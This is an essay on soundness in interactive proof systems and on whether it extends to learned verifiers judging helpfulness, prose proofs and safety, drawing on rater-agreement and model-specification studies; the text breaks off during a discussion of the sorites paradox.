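# Why proof soundness needs a precise set of true statements, and what remains for fuzzy properties

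## What does soundness mean, and why does it need a set of true statements?

In theoretical computer science, a proof system is a procedure in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The prover may lie. The verifier, which usually has much less computing power, decides whether to accept the statement. The system is sound if no prover can make the verifier accept a false statement, except with a small probability stated in advance. Engineers use proof systems to check the work of machines they have no reason to trust, such as a rented server running a long computation.

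The word "false" in that definition presupposes a set of true statements. This is easy to overlook in mathematics, because claims about numbers, graphs or the output of a program already have such a set. People now also use learned verifiers to check claims such as "this essay is helpful" or "this plan is safe". These verifiers are programs, often language models, that learned from training data when to accept a claim. Such claims have no comparable set of true statements, and how much of soundness carries over to them depends on exactly what the definition requires.

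### The definition and its quantifiers

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proof systems in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). They compared the older notion of proof to what an author can write down in a book, and their own to what a lecturer can explain in class, where listeners interrupt with questions. They wanted any proof procedure to let a prover prove true theorems, prevent anyone from proving false ones, and make proofs quick to check, however long they took to find.

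The formal definition in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) begins "Let L be a language". A language here is any set of finite strings of zeros and ones. Since one can encode any statement as such a string, L can be the set of true statements of some kind, such as all true claims of the form "n is prime". The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier may toss coins and must finish in time that grows at most polynomially with the statement's length. The prover and verifier form a proof system for L if they meet two conditions, now called completeness and soundness.

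Completeness: for every x in L, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept x with high probability.

Soundness: for every x outside L and every prover P*, the probability that the verifier V accepts x after interacting with P* is at most s. In symbols,

∀x ∉ L, ∀P*: Pr[V accepts x after interacting with P*] ≤ s.

The number s is the soundness error. In 1989 Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff required the error to fall below 1/|x|ᵏ for every k once the statement x is long enough, where |x| is its length. A common later version, which appears in the appendix to *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, sets s = 1/2, because repeating the procedure t times reduces the error to 2⁻ᵗ.

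The definition covers every prover, so the verifier need not assume anything about the prover it faces. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the verifier need not trust the other machine or know its program; it is enough to trust its own coin tosses. The definition also covers every x outside L, so the guarantee is worst-case over statements too. Suppose a verifier correctly judges 999,999 of a million false statements, but some prover can always convince it of the last one. The verifier is unsound despite its high accuracy. The probability in the definition is taken over coin tosses during a single conversation, not over a sample of statements, so a score on a test set is a different kind of quantity from s.

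Neither soundness nor completeness is very useful alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound for every language and one that accepts everything is complete for every language. The two conditions also treat true and false statements differently, because nobody has to convince the verifier that x lies outside L. A rejection may therefore mean that the statement is false, or only that this prover argued badly.

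### An example: checking a matrix product

Suppose a client has two large n × n matrices, A and B, and receives a matrix C that a server claims is their product. Recomputing the product by schoolbook multiplication takes about n³ steps, which is the work the client wanted to avoid. Freivalds' test, named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks C in only about n² steps.

The language is L = {(A, B, C) : AB = C}, the set of all triples in which the third matrix is the product of the other two. The client, as verifier, tosses n coins to get a column r of n zeros and ones. It computes Br, then A(Br), then Cr, and accepts if A(Br) and Cr are equal. For n = 1,000, these three multiplications of a matrix by a column take about three million elementary multiplications, compared with a billion for the full product AB.

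If AB = C, the columns agree whatever r is, so the verifier always accepts a true statement. For soundness, Rao (2023), in *Lecture 13*, gives a proof of a few lines. Take any triple outside L and let D = AB − C. Because the triple is outside L, D has at least one entry that is not zero; call it dᵢⱼ, in row i and column j. The verifier accepts only if Dr = 0, and in particular only if the i-th entry of Dr is zero:

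dᵢ₁r₁ + dᵢ₂r₂ + … + dᵢₙrₙ = 0.

Since dᵢⱼ ≠ 0, one can solve this for rⱼ:

rⱼ = −(1/dᵢⱼ) · (the sum of dᵢₖrₖ over all k other than j).

Suppose the verifier tosses the coin for rⱼ last, when the right-hand side is already fixed. The coin gives 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, so rⱼ equals the right-hand side with probability 1/2 if that number is 0 or 1, and with probability zero otherwise. A wrong C therefore passes a single test with probability at most 1/2.

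A small example shows that the bound is tight. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest server returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If the coins give r = (1, 1), then A(Br) = (41, 93) while Cr = (41, 94), and the verifier rejects. If they give r = (1, 0), both equal (19, 43), and the verifier accepts. It accepts for the two of the four possible columns r that have a zero in second place, so the server succeeds with probability one half. Adding more errors does not help the server. If it also changes the 19 to 18, the verifier accepts only when r = (0, 0), and the server's chance drops to a quarter.

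To shrink the error, the verifier repeats the test with fresh coins and accepts only if every run passes. A wrong C passes k independent runs with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for k = 20. *INF 554 Lecture 1* (2014) suggests k = 100 for practical use, which brings the error below 10⁻³⁰. It compares this with a 1996 IBM study that put memory errors from cosmic rays at roughly 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per byte per second, so at k = 100 hardware faults are a greater concern than a dishonest server.

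The server must not learn r before it commits to C. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column. The definition rules this out through the order of its quantifiers, which fix the statement and the prover's strategy before the coins are tossed.

### Putting an essay in place of the matrices

Let x now be the string "this essay is helpful" followed by the text of an essay. The verifier is a language model that reads the essay, perhaps questions its author, and accepts or rejects x. The prover is the essay's author, human or machine, who argues for it.

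Most of the definition still makes sense after the substitution. The statement is still a string, and "every prover" still means every strategy for sending messages. The model is a randomized program, so it accepts each essay, under each way of arguing, with a definite probability, and we can still choose s. But "for every x outside L" has no meaning yet. With matrices, that clause covers the triples with AB ≠ C. Here it should cover the unhelpful essays, and nobody has settled which essays those are, or whom an essay should help, for what purpose, and compared with what. Until that is settled, the sentence "this judge is sound with error one in a million" is incomplete rather than false.

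To refute a claim of soundness, a critic needs a statement outside L and a prover who gets it accepted more often than s allows. With the matrix checker, the critic can show that a claimed product C is wrong by multiplying A by B directly. With the essay judge, the critic can produce an essay that the judge passes every time and call it useless, but the judge's makers may reply that it is helpful in an unusual way. Both sides agree on what happened in the experiment but disagree on whether it was a failure. Completeness has the same problem, since its condition must hold "for every x in L" and L is undefined for helpful essays.

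Some essays are useless by anyone's standards, and complexity theory's promise problems place requirements only on clear cases like these. One could also let human judges decide the unclear cases and treat their answers as correct by definition. Each proposal supplies a set, or a pair of sets, without which the soundness condition has no content, so each needs an argument that its choice is the right one.

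### The set that a verifier accepts

One set is always available, and it is the wrong one. Choose an error s, and let A(V) be the set of all statements that some prover can get the verifier V to accept with probability greater than s. (The A stands for "accepted" and has nothing to do with the matrix.) Soundness forbids any statement outside L from belonging to this set, so it is the same thing as the inclusion

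A(V) ⊆ L.

If completeness holds with a success probability above s, it gives the reverse inclusion, L ⊆ A(V), so a system that is also sound accepts exactly the statements in L.

The accepted set A(V) depends only on the verifier's program and on s, not on which statements are true. It is therefore well defined even when the verifier is a language model with billions of parameters, although nobody could realistically list its members, because membership depends on the best possible prover. Someone who finds a wording that makes a judge pass an essay has found one member. This is a failure of soundness only if that member is not in L.

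If L is A(V) itself, the inclusion becomes A(V) ⊆ A(V), which holds for any set. Every verifier is therefore sound for the set it accepts, however badly it is built. For example, a verifier that accepts all strings is sound for the language of all strings, and one that accepts exactly the essays containing the word "therefore" is sound for the language of those essays.

Suppose a programmer implementing the matrix test forgets to toss the coins and always uses r = (1, 0, …, 0). Multiplying a matrix by this column picks out its first column, so the verifier accepts exactly when the first column of C agrees with the first column of AB. This program is sound with error zero for the language of triples that agree in the first column, which is better than the correct test ever achieves. But it is about as unsound as possible for the language of triples with AB = C, because it accepts the answer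 from the server that wrote 51 for 50 every time. The program itself doesn't determine which language to judge it by, so calling it buggy assumes a language that somebody chose on other grounds.

L has to be independent of the verifier V, meaning that L would have been the same if V had been different. L can still be written down after V is built. AB = C meets this condition, because no change to the client's program alters which matrix is the product. Defining "helpful" as whatever this judge accepts violates it, because retraining the judge would then change which essays are helpful, and the judge could never be wrong. It is tempting to define L this way when the verifier is learned, because the trained program may be the most explicit account of the standard that anyone has.

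A verifier can define the set of true statements, provided that the soundness being tested is that of a different verifier. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, uses "true" throughout to mean derivable in a given axiomatic theory. He characterises the resulting sets, which he calls semirecursive, by the machines that check derivations. L is the set of all x for which some string σ exists such that the machine answers yes to the pair (x, σ). Micali then constructs a different and much faster verifier, and asks whether it accepts only statements in L. Because the slow machine defines L, this method cannot show whether the slow machine is itself sound.

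Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledged in 1985 that no formalization can entirely capture an intuitive notion, precisely because the notion is intuitive. They were referring to proof and computation, and their paper widened what counts as a proof. They still took L, the set of true statements, to be an arbitrary set of strings given at the start.

### Determinate, written down, decidable

"L must be precise" can mean at least three things. A set is determinate if every string either belongs to it or doesn't. It is written down if someone has produced a finite definition of it. It is decidable if some algorithm halts on every string and correctly determines whether the string belongs. Soundness can still be possible for a property that no algorithm can compute, but people often conclude otherwise because they confuse the three meanings.

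Soundness can be stated for any determinate set L, even one that nobody can describe, because determinacy is enough to fix which strings the clause "for every x outside L" covers. Most languages can't be described, since there are uncountably many sets of strings but only countably many finite definitions. Even so, any given verifier is either sound or not sound for each of these languages.

A soundness proof usually also needs a definition of truth for the statements it covers, because it starts from an arbitrary false statement and must use what makes it false. In the matrix test, the argument relies on the entry dᵢⱼ, which exists because AB ≠ C. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover claims that y is a quadratic nonresidue modulo m, which means that no number squared leaves the same remainder as y on division by m. In each of n rounds, the verifier secretly tosses a coin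 to choose between sending a random square and sending a random square multiplied by y, and the prover must tell which it was. If y is a nonresidue, the two kinds of message differ, and a powerful enough prover can always tell them apart. If the claim is false, the definition of a residue implies that y is itself a square, so both kinds of message are random squares with the same distribution. The prover can then only guess, and it guesses right in all n rounds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A proof for the essay judge would have to start by supposing that the essay is unhelpful, but no known definition of "unhelpful" would justify the next step.

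Soundness can sometimes be proved with only a partial description of L, the set of true statements. A verifier that rejects everything is sound for any L. More usefully, if we know that some statements certainly belong to L and can show that the verifier accepts only those, then the verifier is sound.

Neither task requires decidability. Arithmetic is the clearest case. Its sentences are about the natural numbers and use addition, multiplication and the phrases "for all" and "there is", as in "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". On the usual view, each sentence is either true or false, whether or not anyone knows which, so the set of true ones is determinate, though a few philosophers of mathematics have doubts about some sentences. Logic textbooks define this set in a page, clause by clause, starting from equations between particular numbers. Yet no algorithm decides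 which sentences belong to it. For every computer program, there is an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly if the program eventually stops, so an algorithm for deciding arithmetic would also decide which programs stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

No checking machine of Micali's kind accepts exactly the true sentences. Suppose one did. Given any sentence, we could search through all possible proof strings for the sentence and for its negation side by side. One of the two is true, so the search would eventually find a proof and show whether the sentence is true. But no procedure can decide this for every sentence.

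Yet some verifiers are sound for arithmetic truth. One example is a program that checks derivations from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, line by line. Its accepted set consists of the sentences derivable from those axioms. If the axioms are true and the rules of inference derive only truths from truths, every sentence in that set is true, and the program is sound. By Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true sentences lie outside the set, so the program is not complete. The undecidability of L therefore rules out completeness here, but not soundness.

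A proof system can sometimes be both sound and complete even when the set of true statements is undecidable. The set of programs that stop is one example. To prove that a program stops, the prover can send the number of steps it takes, and the verifier runs the program for that many steps and checks that it has stopped. This check never accepts a false claim, and every true claim has a proof that it accepts. However, the verifier may have to run for an astronomically long time, which the polynomial time limit of interactive proofs does not allow. Any language with a sound and complete system under that limit is decidable because, as *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* recalls, a computation with a polynomial amount of memory can simulate the best possible prover against the verifier and calculate that prover's chance of success.

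There are only finitely many essays of at most ten thousand words. If the helpful ones form a determinate set, a look-up table can decide which essays belong to it, even if nobody knows which table is right, so undecidability is not an obstacle here. The difficulty is meeting the other two requirements. Nobody has written the set down, which stands in the way of a proof. If there is also no fact of the matter about whether some essays are helpful, the claim of soundness is not yet definite.

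### Sound logics and efficient provers

Logicians also use the word "sound" for theories. A formal system, which consists of axioms and rules of inference, is sound if every sentence derivable in it is true. This again means that one set is contained in another, here the derivable sentences in the true ones, but the definition involves no coins, conversation or error probability. A proof protocol can be sound even when the theory it checks is not. Suppose we add to the Peano axioms the false axiom that there is a largest prime, and write a program that checks derivations in the enlarged theory without error. The program is a sound proof protocol for "derivable in this theory", although the theory itself is unsound. The theory is also inconsistent, so every sentence can be derived in it, including 0 = 1, and the program will accept a derivation of 0 = 1 as valid.

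Under Micali's convention that "true" means derivable, protocol soundness guarantees faithfulness to the axioms, but not that the axioms are any good. If the axioms are bad, even a flawless check can certify the wrong statements. A reader told that a verifier is "sound" therefore still needs to know for which language and, separately, whether membership in that language amounts to the truth they care about.

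Soundness also has a weaker sense, which limits the provers considered. Interactive proofs guard against provers of unlimited power, but many practical systems, which cryptographers call arguments, guard only against provers that run in a feasible amount of time. Thaler explains that arguments allow "proofs" of false statements to exist, provided that finding them would take an infeasible amount of computing power. Micali's computationally sound proofs are of this type. In symbols, "for every P*" becomes "for every P* within the stated limits". The statements that feasible provers can get accepted then lie inside L, up to the allowed error, but A(V) in the original sense may still contain many false statements whose fraudulent proofs would take too much computation to find.

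The weaker guarantee must be stated carefully because, if a fraudulent proof exists, a prover with that proof built into its program runs quickly and cheats every time. Definitions of non-interactive arguments commonly avoid this problem by making a random choice after the cheating program is fixed, such as which member of a family of scrambling functions the parties will use. Micali's first construction gets this randomness from a random oracle, an idealised black box that returns a random answer to each new query, and needs no unproven assumption. His second construction replaces the oracle with a cryptographic function, and its soundness depends on a conjecture.

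By limiting the prover's computing power, Micali obtains a short certificate for the correctness of any computation, and checking it takes far less time than redoing the work. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well founded the limit is. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* treats the result as a fundamentally different notion of a proof system, since soundness holds only against cheaters who stay within the presumed limits. Limiting the prover does not change the range of x, the false statements that soundness must cover. If an essay's writer has only a laptop and an afternoon, the class of provers is considerably narrower, but "every unhelpful essay" is as undefined as it was against a writer of unlimited power.

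## What is undefined about helpfulness, prose proofs and safety?

A property is fuzzy if there is no agreed, exact set of cases that have it. Examples are helpfulness, the correctness of a proof written in prose, and the safety of a plan. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, use the related term "fuzzy task" for work that nobody can check mechanically.

### Where fuzziness comes from

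Philosophers call a property vague if it has borderline cases. If someone deletes a helpful essay one word at a time, the blank page at the end is not helpful, but no single deletion seems to make the difference.

Competent judges can also disagree about a case that neither finds borderline. Two teachers may both read an essay correctly, yet one is sure it is very helpful because it gives a pupil the answer, while the other is sure it is useless because the pupil learns nothing from it.

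Other properties depend on context, including who is asking. An explanation of the tides that uses calculus helps a physics student but not a ten-year-old. If the two teachers agree about both readers, the only problem with the sentence "this essay is helpful" is that it doesn't specify the reader.

Finally, a property can depend on facts that the text doesn't contain. Directions to a hospital are helpful only if the bridge on the route is open. You can't tell from the directions whether it is, and that may change next week.

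These sources often occur together. For example, two judges may disagree because they have different readers in mind, and specifying the intended reader may then end the dispute.

### Ignorance is a different problem

A property can be precise even if nobody knows whether it applies. Nobody has calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, but it either is a 7 or isn't, so we can state what soundness means for claims about it, just as we can for sentences of arithmetic.

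When experts change their verdict on a proof, the reason can be an error they missed rather than a fuzzy standard of correctness. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) re-examined 200 solutions to olympiad-style problems that other experts had already labelled step by step. Under the old labels, 42 were valid. Nie and colleagues relabelled five of these as invalid, and a human expert confirmed the changes. One of the five claimed that if a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, then every internal cut must run right across the large rectangle. A counterexample is a square whose top half is left whole and whose bottom half is divided into two smaller squares. The vertical cut stops halfway up, yet no three pieces share a corner. The earlier graders had missed this false step, but the standard of correctness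 had not changed, so a verifier that accepted the proof was wrong even while the proof was labelled valid.

Reports on proofs can distinguish a proof that is wrong from one that hasn't been fully checked. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) uses the verdict "confirmed mathematical error" only when the reviewer has established a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample. The verdict "verification incomplete" means the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge whether the proof is right.

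When a statement depends on outside facts, sometimes the only problem is also that we don't know them. If the directions name the day of travel, anyone can find out on that day whether the bridge is open. But sometimes the statement doesn't indicate which facts matter, or nobody has thought of the relevant ones, so there is not yet a definite question to answer.

### Helpfulness

All of these sources affect helpfulness. People who compare language models' answers disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 821 usable judgements on pairs of answers from 87 participants, who used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. In 75 repeated comparisons, they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate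 was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better. The gap would make sense if slight preferences mark borderline cases, but with so few comparisons it could also be chance. Some of the changes may be moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

How much people disagree about which of two answers is better varies greatly from pair to pair. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters compared 23 pairs, and their rate of agreement ranged from 0.4 to 1.0. But 21 of the pairs were chosen because language models had disagreed about them, so the figures don't show how common strongly disputed pairs are.

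People can agree about the context of a request and still disagree about which replies are acceptable. Two annotators for *PairPref* (2026) judged, in 400 situations where an assistant had stored a user's preference, whether that preference applied to the current request. They agreed in 99.25% of the situations. They also marked which candidate replies were acceptable, and chose exactly the same set in only 62.0%, though this test is stricter because a difference over a single reply counts as disagreement.

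How much this matters for soundness depends on why raters disagree. An older statistical approach, going back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, assumes that each item has one correct label and that raters report it with errors. On that view, more raters will reduce the uncertainty about the correct label. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead cites evidence that on many subjective tasks disagreement is reproducible and reflects legitimate differences in interpretation. Raters may, for instance, consistently apply different thresholds. In that case more raters give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but don't show whether the essay belongs to L. The repeated judgements suggest that both accounts are partly right, because someone who changes their judgement within three days isn't simply applying a stable standard of their own.

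Detailed scoring rules can help raters agree much more closely. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored 4,134 pieces of advice on three dimensions. They gave identical scores 81% to 88% of the time, and on each dimension more than 97% of their scores were within one point of each other. They used a rubric that had been refined in a calibration phase, which added, among other things, a cap on the score for advice that ignores the user's constraints. The high agreement shows that people can apply this rubric consistently, but the property it measures may or may not be helpfulness, so someone who thinks the cap is too harsh has as much reason to object as before.

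Helpfulness also depends on what happens after the answer is given. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compares the plans users prefer for maths and trivia questions with the plans that help them. Users' preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped, whether help was measured by accuracy, time taken or a combination of the two. Reward models, programs trained to predict human preferences, often agreed with one another more than 80% of the time, and the paper suggests that similar training data is the likely reason. Judges can therefore agree closely for reasons unrelated to whether a plan works.

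### When is a proof in prose correct?

A mathematical proof written in ordinary language seems much closer to the matrix product than to the essay. Many philosophers and mathematicians hold that such a proof is correct if one could turn it into a formal derivation, a list of formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2024) reviews versions of this "Standard View" and its critics. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad holds that judging a proof correct is in effect judging that a formal derivation exists. Jody Azzouni thinks that a proof indicates such a derivation without necessarily encoding it, which would explain why mathematicians agree so well about which proofs are correct. Yacin Hamami requires the translation into a formal derivation to be routine,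 whereas Avigad allows that it may take creative work.

If the Standard View is right, it might supply the exact set that soundness needs, but that set depends on how much the translator may add. If there is no limit, "This is obvious" would count as a correct proof of any theorem that has a formal derivation, because a translator could write the derivation out with enough work. A defender of the view can reply that the derivation must follow the steps of the original argument. That excludes "This is obvious" but leaves open how large a step the translator may fill in. Allowing only routine steps doesn't settle this either, because "routine" has borderline cases and what is routine for a specialist may be impossible for a student.

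Weatherall and Wolfson collect several objections that bear on this point. Michael Detlefsen observes that mathematicians rarely formalise their proofs and don't usually write them in a way that makes formalisation routine. Fenner Tanswell argues that one informal proof can have many formalisations, often in different systems, so it is a mistake to treat it as shorthand for a particular derivation. The choice of system can also affect whether a proof is valid. For example, a proof that relies on the axiom of choice is valid in standard set theory but not in set theory without that axiom. Brendan Larvor argues that if an informal proof is just a string of symbols, the Standard View is trivial, but if it also has meaning, a formal derivation may not capture everything the proof achieves.

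Other critics doubt that formal correctness is what matters. Yehuda Rav imagines an oracle that settles every mathematical question, and argues that it would doom mathematics, because mathematicians develop their methods and concepts by searching for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves argue that a proof can be formally correct but worthless, or incorrect but very valuable. They add that logicians designed formal systems to fit good informal arguments, so the fit doesn't show that the arguments were good because of formal derivations. These objections are reasons to doubt that the set of formalisable proofs is the right choice of L. They don't make the set any less exact, whereas Tanswell's and Detlefsen's points make it harder to say what the set is.

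### How often expert graders disagree

People who grade proofs have to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and the answer depends on their purpose. Nie and colleagues wrote a separate standard for each of their collections of proofs. For the olympiad-style problems, a solution is invalid if it omits a nontrivial argument, even if the intended strategy is apparent. The standard for research-level proofs is more lenient. A gap is minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, and there is no verified reason that the route fails, even if the missing derivation is hard to supply. The same text could therefore be valid under one standard and invalid under the other, even when graders agree about the mathematics.

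Even with a shared marking scheme, graders often give different marks. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two experts graded the resulting 48 texts from 0 to 7. Their marks were identical for 58% of the texts, within one point for 85% and within two points for 94%. Soundness needs only a decision to accept or reject, so the 58% figure makes the problem look harder than it is. The paper cites agreement of about 90.4% for competitions that grade proofs as right or wrong. Graders there still disagree on nearly one judgement in ten, even though the organisers chose problems with clear solutions.

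Agreement also depends on what graders are asked about the proof. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems, several people independently graded answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. On a four-point scale of overall progress, they matched exactly in 56.2% of comparisons and came within one point in 89.6%. *IMProofBench* expects the regular graders to do better, because they know their own questions more thoroughly. Some of the disagreement would therefore probably disappear if everyone understood the problem equally well.

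First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, shows that experts can be unsure how to grade a proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 specialists refereed 39 AI-written solutions, with two or three referees for each. They chose between "essentially flawless", minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. Most verdicts on the same solution were close, but some referees asked the editors where one category ended and the next began. The editors gave them a practical test, which was that an error or gap needs only minor revisions if the referee would be confident enough in another specialist's repair not to check it.

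This test relies on a prediction about a repair that nobody has made. One solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence) depended on a "fact" that was supposedly in the literature, but the referees found that it wasn't there. They thought it was probably true but agreed that proving it would take substantial work, and they debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. A proof of the "fact" would settle whether it is true, but not how much credit a solution deserves for relying on it.

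Researchers who want a clean test set often remove the disputed cases. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a benchmark from the same First Proof solutions. It first drops all the solutions from one system, which had made many errors. It then keeps only the 16 solutions on which the referees agreed. Each system had submitted nine or ten solutions, so requiring agreement removed 13 or 14 from the other systems. A verifier's score on the 16 is weak evidence of how it handles the excluded solutions.

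Another common approach is to use a procedure to produce a single grade. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests graders of university-level proofs, had 48 expert evaluators work in pairs where possible, and a third expert settled disagreements. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) had its experts discuss their differences. It attributes small differences in partial credit to ambiguity in natural-language proofs and to subjective judgement, which remained even with a marking scheme. Discussion removes mistakes, and a third vote always yields a result, but neither shows that the text had a definite grade beforehand.

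A pass mark can involve the same choice without making it explicit. In First Proof's third batch, from October 2026, thirty experts scored correctness separately from exposition and attribution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the strongest system, ProofCouncil, passed nine of ten problems. Passing required a mean correctness score of at least 0.5, which allows minor errors that are easy to fix. A proof with such an error is outside L if L contains only flawless proofs, but may be in L if L includes proofs that a specialist can repair.

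Whether a prose proof is valid depends little on outside facts, since the text and the mathematics determine nearly everything. The main uncertainty is how complete the proof must be, and for which reader. A proof with a false step that can't be repaired is invalid under any standard of completeness.

### Safety depends on a world and a list of harms

Suppose a town asks an AI system how to improve its drinking water, and the system proposes a new disinfectant. The statement to check is "this plan causes no harm". An engineer whose model of the water supply includes only bacteria may find the plan harmless. Another engineer, whose model includes the pipes, some of which are old lead, may find it harmful because the disinfectant could dissolve lead into the water. Both engineers reason correctly from their own models.

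They also need to know which harms count. The plan might raise water bills or kill fish downstream, and keeping the old disinfectant has risks of its own. Since nearly every plan carries some risk, there must be a threshold too. Let M be a model of the world, H a list of harms and p the highest acceptable probability. One possible set of true statements is then

L(M, H, p) = {x : according to M, carrying out plan x leads to a harm in H with probability at most p}.

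If M gives every plan a definite probability of harm, this set is precisely defined, however hard it is to compute. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000. The model without pipes might give the plan a 1 in 100,000 probability of harm, and the model with pipes 1 in 50, so the plan belongs to the first model's set but not the second's. A proof that x belongs to L(M, H, p) protects the town only if M includes whatever would cause the harm, and nobody can be sure that it does, because there may be causes they haven't thought of.

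Safety also depends on context. Telling a nurse the maximum dose of a medicine is usually safe, but the same sentence may be dangerous for someone planning an overdose. A verifier that is given only the sentence can't distinguish the two cases.

### Conflicts in written rules for language models

Language model developers have tried to define acceptable behaviour, including safe behaviour, in documents called model specifications or constitutions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) summarises work by Buyl and colleagues, who found that the principles in such documents conflict or are underspecified, which leaves annotators and training algorithms considerable discretion.

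Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models wrote user requests that put the two values in a pair in conflict, including versions in which the user strongly favours one side. From more than 410,000 requests, they selected a diverse subset of 300,000. Twelve language models from four companies answered these requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially across most of the models on more than 70,000 requests.

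Different companies may want different behaviour, so this divergence alone doesn't show that any specification is unclear. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the whole specification and judged whether each answer complied. By majority vote, all five models broke the specification on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of the requests where their answers strongly disagreed. When five quite different answers to a request all fail, the specification itself may be at fault. In one case, granting a request for risky information broke the safety rules, while refusing it broke the instruction to assume the user's best intentions.

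The judges also disagreed about what the rules meant. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. One disputed answer was a home-school science curriculum that omitted evolution and climate change at a parent's request. o3 passed it because everything in it was accurate. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories violated the rule on factual accuracy. The judges had the full specification, and neither of these two had overlooked the rule. Adding a sentence to the specification could settle this case.

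The requests were designed to create conflicts, so the numbers don't measure how often a specification fails in ordinary use. The judges were language models, and some of their disagreement may be error, although Zhang and colleagues checked disputed cases and attributed most of them to different interpretations. The judges' verdicts covered the whole specification, not only its safety rules.

Contradiction and ambiguity affect L differently. Suppose L contains only answers that comply with every rule. If the rules contradict each other for some request, no answer to it is in L. L is still exactly defined, though it is unlikely to be the intended set. If a rule is ambiguous, as with the curriculum, the specification doesn't determine whether the answer is in L.

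### What happens to "x is outside L"

If x is a borderline case, "x is outside L" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, so it is unclear whether soundness requires a verifier to reject x. A blank page submitted as an essay is still clearly outside L. Whether clear cases like this are enough to state a useful guarantee depends partly on one's theory of vagueness.

If competent judges disagree, each judge's standard defines a different set, and "outside L" is ambiguous until someone specifies which set L is. A verifier that accepts the essay with the ready-made answer may be sound by one teacher's standard and unsound by the other's.

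Sometimes a statement has no fixed truth value because the string x leaves out context. "This explanation of the tides is helpful" is an example, but "this explanation is helpful to a ten-year-old who has not learned calculus" may have a fixed truth value. Adding the context to the statement solves the problem if we know which parts of the context matter and the verifier can trust what the statement says about them.

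Agreeing on definitions doesn't solve the problem of missing facts about the world. Suppose everyone agrees that the disinfectant plan is safe if the town's pipes are copper and unsafe if they are lead, but the verifier sees only the plan and the prover's messages. If the pipes are copper, the plan is in L, and completeness requires that an honest prover can convince the verifier with high probability, say 0.9. If the pipes are lead, the plan is outside L, but a dishonest prover can send the same messages, and the verifier will accept with the same probability. A verifier with only this information therefore can't have both completeness and a small soundness error. It would have to inspect the pipes, or the statement would have to become "this plan is safe if the pipes are copper", in which case the town would still need to check its pipes.

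## Can a vague property still say which statements are false?

Suppose a thousand-word explanation of the tides is clearly helpful to a particular reader, and we delete its words one at a time, starting from the end. Let eₙ be the version with n words left. The blank page e₀ is not helpful, so a sound verifier must reject it. It is less obvious whether the verifier must reject e₄₀₀, and an ancient argument seems to show that there is no good place to put the boundary between helpful and unhelpful versions.

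### The sorites paradox

The argument is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap. Adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so two grains are not a heap, and after enough steps it follows that a million grains are not a heap. Similarly, if the essay eₙ is helpful, then eₙ₋₁ seems helpful too, since it is only one word shorter. Repeating this step a thousand times leads to the conclusion that the blank page is helpful.

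According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025), a sorites argument needs only an ordered series in which each item differs slightly from the next, and a word that applies at one end but not the other. Such a series exists for almost any judgement about the quality of a text, because a sequence of small edits can turn a good text into a bad one.

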